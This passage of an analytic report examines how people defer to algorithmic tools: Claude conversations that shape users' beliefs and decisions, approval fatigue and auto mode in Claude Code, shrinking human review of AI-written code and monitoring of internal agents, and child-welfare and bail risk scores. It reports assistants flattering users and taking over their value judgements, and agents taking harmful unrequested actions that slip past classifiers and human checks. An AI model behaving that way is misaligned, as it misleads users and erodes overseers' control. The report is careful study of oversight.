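The study also measures *action distortion potential*, which concerns users who hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values. At the mild level, a user asks about a small matter ("should I send this now?") but keeps control. At the moderate level, she regularly asks "what should I do" and hands over significant decisions. At the severe level, she does this in many areas of her life.

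Anthropic gives rates of about 1 in 47 conversations for mild cases, 1 in 113 for moderate and 1 in 6,000 for severe. Moderate and severe cases together account for about 13,000 conversations, roughly 24 times as many as for authority projection. People evidently hand over decisions far more often than they state their deference.

The potential for distortion varies by subject. About 40% of conversations concerned software, and fewer than 1% of those showed a moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. The share was about 5% for health and about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, though a chart in Anthropic's own account of the research shows a figure closer to 9.5% for relationships. The overall rate for Claude is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for an assistant with fewer programmers among its users.

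Many of these users wanted words to send to someone else. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, supplying exact wording, emojis and timing ("wait 3-4 hours"). Users asked what to say, accepted the text with little or no change, and came back for the next instruction. In other conversations, the assistant wrote break-up scripts, job interview answers and legal documents.

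Copying a draft word for word doesn't by itself amount to deference. A person who knows what she wants to tell her landlord may let an assistant write the letter because it spells better than she does, but she still decides what the letter says. In the romantic conversations, users often hadn't decided what they wanted to say, so the assistant supplied the purpose of the message as well as the wording. The recipient had no way of knowing this and would have read the message as a sign of what the sender felt, much as the judge in the face search case read "93% match" without seeing the photograph.

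The researchers write that users "appear to" send these texts unchanged, and the caution is justified because a conversation can show somebody typing "perfect, I'll send this" but not whether she sent it. The researchers also didn't read these exchanges. To protect privacy, a language model summarized groups of similar conversations, and the phrases it put in quotation marks are illustrations rather than exact quotations. During development, the researchers noticed that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

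In about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%), the classifier found signs in what users reported back that they had acted against their own values. One summary covers about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and regretted it. They said things like "it wasn't me" or wished they had trusted their intuition. The count is probably too low, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the assistant. It also leaves out people who sent a scripted message and were happy with the result, so it can't show what share of these messages turned out badly.

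Signs of such harm were more common where authority projection was stronger, which fits the idea that people act more readily on the word of an authority. But users who treat Claude as a mentor are also more likely to come back and tell it what happened, so the researchers would see more of their regrets even if they had no more than other users.

### Why users like being told

Staff in the office with the fraud score deferred to it because checking took time or disagreeing got them into trouble. Claude's users had no supervisor or queue, but they still asked for verdicts ("am I wrong?") and scripts ("write this for me") and mostly accepted what they got. They pushed back more often on drafted actions than on moral verdicts. Anthropic describes these users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude going along instead of turning the question back to them.

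The same researchers studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion and in every subject area they examined. Somebody who asks whether her partner is treating her badly may well prefer a direct answer, such as "yes, leave", to questions about what she wants from the relationship.

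Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. The researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, which made low ratings almost guaranteed, so the ratings are weak evidence that people enjoy such advice only until they follow it. The third kind of case is more concerning, because people who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated the conversations above average. They didn't know that anything was wrong, so they had no reason to complain.

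People who rate conversations are also unusual, and may do so mainly when an answer strikes them as very good or very bad. This matters for another of the study's findings, that the share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most clearly from about June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual. It also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. People may have grown more comfortable bringing personal problems to the assistant. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people pressed thumbs down over errors such as a wrong date, and personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

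User ratings can also shape the product. Developers often train an assistant with a *preference model*, a program that learns from people's choices to predict which of two replies they would like better. If users prefer verdicts, training could teach the assistant to give them. The researchers tested this with 360 invented conversations designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgement. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each and used a preference model to select the highest-rated ones. This selection did not much change how often replies took over the user's judgement.

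The result is mildly reassuring about that preference model, which its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It didn't favour verdicts as users apparently did, but it didn't correct for their preference either. The test also shows how hard the distinction is to draw. The grading model sometimes judged identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best". A user who had already decided to do whatever the assistant told her would probably treat both replies the same way.

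### When it is reasonable to defer

None of this shows that people should stop taking advice from chat assistants. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not harmful in itself. Children rightly defer to their parents, and it is normal to treat a doctor as an authority. Even losing a skill need not matter, as in their example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars once she has satellite positioning but still gets where she wants to go.

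Suppose a person working alone would correctly answer 60 of 100 questions about her tax return, and an assistant would answer 85 correctly. If she can't tell which 15 it gets wrong, she does best by following it every time. If she kept her own answer whenever the two disagreed, she would get only 60 right. Somebody who can't afford an accountant may have no other realistic source of advice.

This only works if she can tell that the assistant is better than she is at answering the question. With a tax return she may eventually find out, because the tax office corrects mistakes, but she won't get a correction for a wrong answer about why her sister stopped calling. The assistant answers both questions in the same confident style, and a good record on tax is not evidence that it is right about her sister. In the Claude study, possible false beliefs were most often about the thoughts and feelings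 of people outside the conversation. The assistant's only information about these people comes from one side of the quarrel.

The assistant may also simply agree with her. Researchers call an assistant's habit of flattering or agreeing with its user *sycophancy*, and it was the most common way these conversations could distort somebody's beliefs. Agreement is evidence that she is right only if it would have been less likely had she been wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her partner is manipulating her. A friend who knows them both would agree 80% of the time if the suspicion were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If the friend agrees, she should raise her estimate to 63%. An assistant that hears only her account might agree 90% of the time if the suspicion were true and 80% if it were false, so its agreement should raise her estimate only to 33%, however emphatic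 the wording.

She could get more useful advice from the same assistant by not revealing the answer she expects. For example, she could describe the argument without saying which of the two people she is. The advice would still depend on her memory of the argument, but the assistant could no longer side with her just because she is the user.

The comparison with doctors has a weakness too. A patient trusts a doctor partly because she trained for years, had her competence and ethics assessed, and can lose her licence. Sharma and colleagues mention this training as the profession's answer to doctors' power over patients. The licence also covers a particular field, so a patient has no reason to think her cardiologist is an expert on contracts. A general-purpose assistant has no such boundary, so users have to judge for themselves which subjects to trust it on, usually without having seen how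 well it performs in each.

Adults may also decide how much of their own lives to hand over to an assistant. A person who lets one plan her meals, or even her love life, may be choosing poorly, but the choice is mostly hers. A caseworker has no such freedom with a claimant's rent money, because her office gave her authority over the payment on the understanding that she would make the decision herself, and the claimant never agreed to let a chat assistant judge his honesty.

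A caseworker's deference to a chat assistant is also harder to detect than deference to a fraud score. The score is recorded in the file, and an investigator can test its influence by hiding it from half the staff and comparing the two groups' decisions. If a caseworker consults an assistant on her own phone, the file contains only her decision and her reasons, in prose that the assistant may have written. An investigator who asked the assistant the same question might get a different answer. The office would have to learn that she had consulted the assistant before it could estimate how often it had changed her mind, and she might tell them only if she believed that using it was allowed.

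## How users of AI agents move from approving steps to delegating the work

Somebody who gets advice from a chat assistant still has to act on it. An agent can act by itself, using tools to run programs, edit files or send messages. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, originally proposed a command or file change and carried it out only after the user approved it. This is step 5 on the ten-step scale of automation.

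Suppose a developer asks such an agent to repair a login page. On the first day she reads every command before approving it. By the second week she has seen the agent list the files in a folder several hundred times, and she approves the command before she finishes reading it. She then lets the agent run that type of command without asking. A month later she lets it run any command without asking, and reads only the finished change. Then she starts running four agents at once and can't read all their changes, so she opens a few and accepts the rest.

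There is evidence for each of these stages, but it comes from different groups of people, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for people ceasing to pay close attention to the prompts they approve. Users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%.

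A high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention, because most of the commands are safe and a careful developer would approve them too. A low override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are deferring to a fraud score for the same reason. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently can disagree. But a plan leaves more room for opinion than a command to list files, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a small change.

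In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, which judges whether each command is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

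The testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful at work. Having nothing to lose doesn't explain why the testers became less careful as the session went on, though boredom with a paid task might. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Even so, a tired person seems to add little as a second check. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through.

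If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each command takes 20 seconds to understand, a developer who reads every prompt properly will spend over an hour a day on commands that are nearly all harmless. As with an accurate fraud score, checking soon stops seeming worth the effort.

### Standing permission

Users can avoid the prompts by writing a rule that approves a type of command in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts.

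Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users used full automatic approval, in which the agent runs without any manual approval, more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, though users could equally have grown impatient with approving each step. The comparison is also partly between different kinds of people. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start.

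The study also measured how long the agent worked in a single *turn*, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, so most delegation was still brief. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests that people's habits contributed to it as well as better software. But turn length is only a rough measure of delegation, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

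### Whether interruptions replace approvals

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, and haven't necessarily given up oversight.

The increase in interruptions is small compared with the number of approvals it would have to replace. Suppose 100 turns contain ten actions each. A new user who sees every action and rejects 3% stops the agent 30 times and interrupts it another 5. An experienced user with full automatic approval stops it only 9 times, and not all of those would be corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing context or correct the agent. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and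 in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone.

However, the testers' experience suggests that many approvals do little to prevent harm. A developer who notices the agent editing the wrong database and interrupts it may prevent more harm than someone who approves a thousand steps without reading them.

Developers who turn on automatic approval can still oversee the agent by watching it work, but they lose most of that oversight if they start it and go to lunch. The averages can't show how many users do each, or whether the people who approve everything are the ones who interrupt. The most useful figure would be how often users stop a harmful action in time during sessions with automatic approval.

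The agent can also stop to ask the user for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions help only if they come at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may not.

People seem to be less involved when agents do harder work. For agents that Anthropic's customers had built with its models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of actions on complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which may explain much of the difference.

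Watching an agent and interrupting it suits software development better than many other kinds of work, because a developer can test a change before releasing it and usually undo a bad one. If the imaginary benefits office let an agent stop payments, a caseworker who interrupted it a day late could restore the money, but the claimant might already have missed a rent payment.

### Reviewing only the finished work

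A developer who no longer follows the steps can still have someone check the result. At many companies, programmers submit a *pull request*, a set of changes that colleagues can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this check at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

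Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise was a company-wide trend, and the study's main estimate is that AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic review by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

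| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before, but about nine times as many changes had no human review at all.

The usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it shows little else. The merge rate measures how many changes passed review, and review had become easier to pass. A reversal happens only when someone notices a fault and undoes the change instead of patching it. Neither figure captures code that works now but that nobody will understand next year.

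The flat rates are even weaker evidence of the quality of the reviews. AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, human reviewers may never have caught many, or faults may have been building up unnoticed. A reviewer who approved code without commenting may still have read it. The company could learn more by assigning human review to a random share of pull requests and comparing the faults found in them over the following year with those found in the rest.

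Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. Reviewers apparently engaged with the AI's code when they looked at it, but there was too much for them to look at all of it.

Conditions for AI at the company were unusually favourable, with no limits on spending for the tools, so other firms may not see the same gain. Open-source projects show a similar loss of review, but mainly among some contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappeared after weighting by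 contributor.

The review rate fell below 30% among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators". Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the difference reflects who these people are or how they already worked.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review, and that contributors who didn't own the code got faster approval than core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research in which people often steered the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. Someone who has steered an agent for an hour may know the code well, but she is checking work she directed, and a colleague might have noticed that her instructions were wrong.

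### Sampling, and the work that Claude "leads"

Once agents produce more than people can read, the obvious next step is to check only a sample. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic study, which found that by August 2026 agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them. The agents also spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so any remaining check can look like a delay. A Russian report on the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that in some teams, reading everything from these sessions could take more than half the working week.

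Sampling can show how well an agent works overall, but it catches few individual errors. Suppose a developer receives 400 changes a month, 8 of them faulty, and reads 20 at random. She has about a one-in-three chance of seeing even one of the faulty changes. Over a year she would get a rough idea of the error rate, but about 95% of the faulty changes would go through unread.

Anthropic uses software to select records of its AI agents' work for people to review. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. One automatic monitor screened every action before it ran. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reached a person. Employees also see other cases when they supervise their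 own agents. The 50 are the cases the software ranks highest, so reviewing them can't show how many problems it misses.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development it had delegated to AI. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI collaborates and may do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

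Work rated AL4 is supposed to be supervised, but the rating doesn't distinguish between a person who reads everything and one who reads a twentieth. The 26% therefore measures delegation and is little evidence of how closely people checked the work. Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages, and it acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. A model might accept an agent's confident progress report as proof that the work was finished, or miss corrections that people made aloud. A constant error of this kind wouldn't produce a rise from 1% to 26%, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact level. Outside raters could check both by judging a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

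Other evidence suggests that full delegation is still unusual at Anthropic. In an earlier survey by the company, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the company from August to October 2026. It found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR cautioned that Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence it considered most useful.

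### When a habit becomes the default

Claude Code asked for approval by default, so users who let it run everything without approval gave it a different role from the standard one. Anthropic built the option that allowed this, but named it "dangerously-skip-permissions" and considered it unsafe in most situations.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a classifier reviews each action in place of the user. At first it was optional and, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, needed an administrator's approval. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Its published reasons included its customers' habits, namely the 97% approval rate and the spread of standing permissions.

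A developer who leaves the agent to work alone is now using it as advertised. Anthropic promotes auto mode for tasks that run for hours, and says that business customers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. That comparison isn't an experiment, and keen users probably adopted the mode first, so the mode may not have caused the increase. The agent's assigned role is now closer to its role in use, mainly because Anthropic changed the assigned role.

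Auto mode may well be safer than having users approve requests by reflex. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. The developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

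A default also changes how people work when they never chose to stop approving steps. Only a quarter of sessions had started in the mode without prompts, but auto mode applies to everyone on the affected plans who hasn't chosen another setting. New users now start by giving the agent about as much autonomy as others gave it after hundreds of sessions, but without having seen it propose bad commands. Future usage figures will also be harder to interpret, since a session without manual approvals may only mean that the user didn't change the settings.

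Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. But approval prompts are no longer on by default, so a developer now has to recognise that a change is high-stakes and turn them on.

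## When staff ignore a tool or give it a smaller role

Users of Claude Code gave the agent more freedom the longer they used it. By contrast, researchers who studied child-protection agencies in the United States found that staff disregarded many of the risk scores they were shown, including some labeled "mandatory". One such agency has shown its staff risk scores since 2016.

These agencies take reports from teachers, doctors, police and relatives, and decide whether to investigate the family or close the report. An unnecessary investigation is intrusive and frightening, while closing the wrong report can leave a child in danger. Statistical models calculate the scores, which run from 1 to 20, from a family's records, such as earlier reports and use of public services. The scores mainly estimate how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, and mostly leave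 out what the caller has just said.

### Wrong scores at a hotline in Pennsylvania

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The worker who takes a call gathers the facts, searches the county's records for the people involved and recommends whether to investigate. She runs the tool only after making this recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If the tool scores the risk of removal at 18 or more, the screen labels the report a mandatory investigation, and the worker can close it only with a supervisor's approval.

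For well over a year, without staff knowing, a fault gave the model zeros instead of some true figures, so the score left out parts of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown on the screen with corrected ones.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, both groups would have had the same chance of an investigation. Staff investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory, and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They closed about a third of the "mandatory" reports without an investigation, even though this required a supervisor's approval.

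This is good evidence that the workers read the records, but weaker evidence that they could recognise a bad prediction, because they could look up the missing figures in another program. A score can also be wrong when all its inputs are right, and the fault didn't test whether workers could spot such errors. Part of the pattern may also come from the researchers' use of scores that the county recalculated later, when some details had changed, such as who was suspected of harming the child. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the staff would seem to have recognised that the original score was too low when they had only investigated the family. De-Arteaga and her colleagues think these later changes mattered less than the zeros.

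After accounting for differences between the reports, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that staff mainly corrected for scores that were too low. At the same displayed score, they were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low, but less than 4 points less likely if it was too high. Staff can easily notice history missing from a score when the records show it, but nothing in the records proves that a high score is too high. A hotline worker also has more to fear from closing a report on a child who is later hurt than from starting an unnecessary investigation.

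The tool did change which reports the county investigated. The overall share investigated was about 45% both before and after the launch, but among reports that the corrected score would mark mandatory, it rose from 58% to 71%. That gives a switch fraction of 0.13 / 0.42, meaning that staff investigated 31% of the reports in this group that they would otherwise have closed. The estimate is rough because it compares two periods and uses corrected scores instead of the ones staff saw. The switch fraction for the Dane County judges was about 20%.

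The displayed score can't fully explain the rise, though. Once the tool was in use, staff investigated the reports with the highest corrected scores at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Perhaps they learned from the launch and its three-hour training session to give more weight to a long family record. Something else may also have changed that August, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of a new policy or a different mix of calls.

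### Whether workers reduced the algorithm's racial gap

In the best-known study of the Allegheny tool, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the score had decided by itself. They imagined a rule under which the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, and compared it with the real decisions. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper, repeated the calculations:

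| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Imagined rule, score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The table shows that the score would have widened the disparity considerably if staff had obeyed it, but they mostly carried on as before, and the disparity hardly changed. The title of the original paper credits workers with reducing it. They did so compared with an imagined rule of always obeying the score, but nobody ever applied that rule to a family.

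The imagined rule would also have investigated more of these children than staff did, about 59% compared with about 47% in the corrected data. Cheng and her colleagues had chosen a cut-off of 15 partly because it led to about as many investigations as staff actually made, but this was true only in the first dataset, not in the corrected one. They had also tried every other cut-off from 10 to 20 on the first dataset. Each produced a wider gap than the workers' decisions did, though the gap at 15 was nearly the widest.

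Correcting the data reversed one result. In the original data, the rule was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%, counting a decision to investigate as right if the authorities later removed the child or someone soon reported the family again. In the corrected data, the staff were slightly ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the figures show whether the rule or the staff were more accurate. The measure was doubtful anyway, because investigating a family changes the chance that the authorities will remove the child.

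The researchers also watched and interviewed 13 hotline staff in 2021. Nine thought the tool scored families too high if they had long dealings with public services and too low if they had few. One worker explained that a poor family on welfare would score higher than a similar one with private insurance, because the second family's therapist was private too. In one case, a judge had ordered a report on a family whose child was already in custody. The score was 20, the maximum, but the worker wanted to close the report because she saw no point in investigating a home where the child wasn't living. In another, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The recommendation on screen was to close the report, but the worker intended to override it.

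Because Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, such corrections could narrow the racial gap even if nobody had race in mind. A supervisor told the researchers that the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". But the interviews took place three to five years after the decisions in the table, and by then the county was using a second version of the tool.

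### What caseworkers say to each other about a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on recordings of caseworkers' discussions, because people who explain a decision years later may make it sound more considered than it was. In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers decide together which reports to investigate. During a trial of a new risk score, the county showed the score to randomly chosen teams and filmed 52 meetings. The researchers could use 41 of the recordings, which covered 207 reports.

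The teams spent about 12 minutes on a report. They read the family's history, then the new allegation, and talked until they were close to a decision. Teams with access to the score opened it at that point. When it agreed with them, they said it made sense and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. When it disagreed, they gave reasons why it must be wrong, such as that it relied too much on the past or was probably "because of the alcohol". Some teams guessed the score before they looked.

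Caseworkers considered very high and very low scores but didn't find those in the middle useful. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score the authorities later removed from home, but nobody discussed it. It was 35% at the top score of 20 and under 5% for scores below 9. Removal was therefore less likely than not for a child with a middle score, although the caseworkers seem to have thought the chances were even.

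The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team was about to close the report, saw a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other) and decided that someone should look into it instead. Staff otherwise used the score to confirm their decisions, although the county had instructed them to factor it into the final decision.

A statistical test on the transcripts found no significant link between scores and decisions, but there were too few reports for it to detect a moderate one. The results are compatible with the odds of an investigation being three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The transcripts themselves are better evidence than the test, but they come from the tool's first months, and the caseworkers knew researchers were watching, which may have encouraged them to show that they could think for themselves.

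### A score that appeared only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. Vaithianathan helped design the Allegheny tool. In the western county too, teams discussed each report, for about 15 minutes at most. After the tool launched in December 2021, a technical limitation meant that the software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which created an unplanned comparison.

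They report that access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk families and more likely to choose an informal assessment for some of those they did pursue. In their regressions, the likelihood of investigation fell by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points for reports in the "low" band, and they found no such reduction for high-risk reports. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, even though teams were consulting the score more often.

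These figures are uncertain. The dataset has about 130,000 entries, but the main regressions use only 6,845. In those regressions, use of the score is associated with fewer investigations, but in a simple comparison of 12,243 entries elsewhere in the paper, investigations were more common with the score (46%) than without it (39%). Morning teams also investigated more reports than afternoon teams, and the researchers couldn't check whether this was true before the tool was introduced because the county's older timestamps were unreliable. It is safer to conclude that the score didn't dictate decisions in these meetings than to rely on any particular percentage.

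The effect may have faded because teams stopped caring about the score. Or they may have learned its pattern and begun to apply it in the afternoon meetings too, in which case the tool had more influence than before, even though the comparison showed less.

The scores affected decisions at different points on the scale in the three counties. In the western county, they made a difference at the lower end. Eiermann and colleagues report that a wider trial in Douglas County found slightly more investigations of high-risk families and no change for low-risk ones. In Allegheny, decisions changed at both ends. Part of the difference may come from what each county attached to the score. Allegheny's mandatory label applied only to high scores, and Cheng and Chouldechova found that once a report carried the label, the height of the score made no detectable difference. The western county had no such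 label, but its screen showed the risk band in colour, and investigations became more common where the colour changed from orange to red. Haim and Vaithianathan found no effect at most of the other boundaries.

### Judges who depart from recommendations

Governments introduced risk scores for bail partly to keep fewer people in jail before trial. De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed the early research and report that some studies found no reduction, while others found a much smaller one than reformers had hoped for. They attribute this largely to wide differences in how closely judges followed the recommendations.

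Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, as Cheng and Chouldechova summarise it, shows that uneven compliance can widen a racial gap even when a policy recommends the same treatment for Black and white defendants with the same low or moderate risk. Judges in whiter counties were more willing to accept the default of releasing low-risk defendants, and judges overrode the recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants without cash bail more often when the defendant was Black. Cheng and colleagues add that the resulting decisions were more unequal than either the recommendations or the judges' own earlier decisions.

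Staff in Allegheny County kept a racial gap from widening by departing from a score, but judges in Kentucky widened one when they departed from recommendations. Either result can come with a high override rate, so a high rate isn't evidence that people are protecting anyone from the tool. One difference may be that hotline staff talk to each other and a supervisor reads each report, whereas a judge usually decides alone. Two judges in different counties may never learn that they treat the same recommendation differently.

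Judges also correct mistakes selectively. De-Arteaga and her colleagues describe a study from Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly low. Hotline staff did nearly the opposite with risk scores, correcting scores that were too low much more than those that were too high. People with the power to override seem to use it mostly against the kind of mistake that worries them and leave the other kind uncorrected.

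### What differs where tools took over

Herrmann's notion of a convention suggested asking whose behaviour needs explaining to colleagues. In the filmed meetings, the caseworkers explained the score's behaviour, not their own. At naviHealth, where managers set a target for matching the nH Predict estimates, it was the case managers who had to explain themselves. The settings differ in other ways too:

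| Setting | When people saw the result | What it set in motion | Its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | After reading the records and making a recommendation | For the highest scores, an investigation unless a supervisor agreed to close the report | Staff closed about a third of "mandatory" reports |
| Douglas County teams | After discussing the report | Nothing | Two changed decisions on film |
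| Dane County bail hearings | Together with the police statement | Nothing | Judges switched in about one contested case in five |
| naviHealth | Early in the patient's stay | Review dates and a staff target | Strong, according to former employees |
| Face search in Jacksonville Beach | Before police had a suspect | A lineup and a warrant | An arrest, according to the man's lawsuit |

Staff have independent information in nearly every row, so it can't be enough by itself. Even naviHealth's case managers could see how their patients were doing. It seems to matter more whether people have already used that information when the tool's result arrives. A hotline worker has read the file and formed an opinion by then, so she can check the score without extra work, and the model of when checking is worth the effort predicts that she will keep checking. In the imaginary benefits office, the score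 arrives before anyone has opened the file.

Teams that disregarded the score had to read each report anyway, so agreeing with the score saved them no time. Having plenty of time doesn't explain the difference, because teams disregarded the score even with no more than twelve minutes per report, which is little for a decision about a child's safety.

Professional standing explains less than one might expect about who defers to a tool. Eiermann and colleagues note that child-welfare workers tend to leave the job early and have a weaker position than judges, yet they were quite willing to say that the score was wrong. Among the hotline staff in Allegheny, experience made a small difference. Other things being equal, each additional point on the score went with a 0.8-point higher chance of an investigation for workers who had done the job before the tool arrived, and a 1.1-point higher chance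 for regular staff who joined later. But temporary workers followed the score no more closely than the veterans did, which counts against the idea that the least established people defer most.

Blame in child protection is very uneven, but it depends on what happens to the child, not on whether the worker agreed with the software. A worker therefore has little reason to rely on a low score to protect her from blame. She may have a reason to act on a high one, and both of the changed decisions in Douglas County went in that direction. The fading effect on low-risk reports in the western county would also fit this explanation if the first months were the exception and workers then became cautious again.

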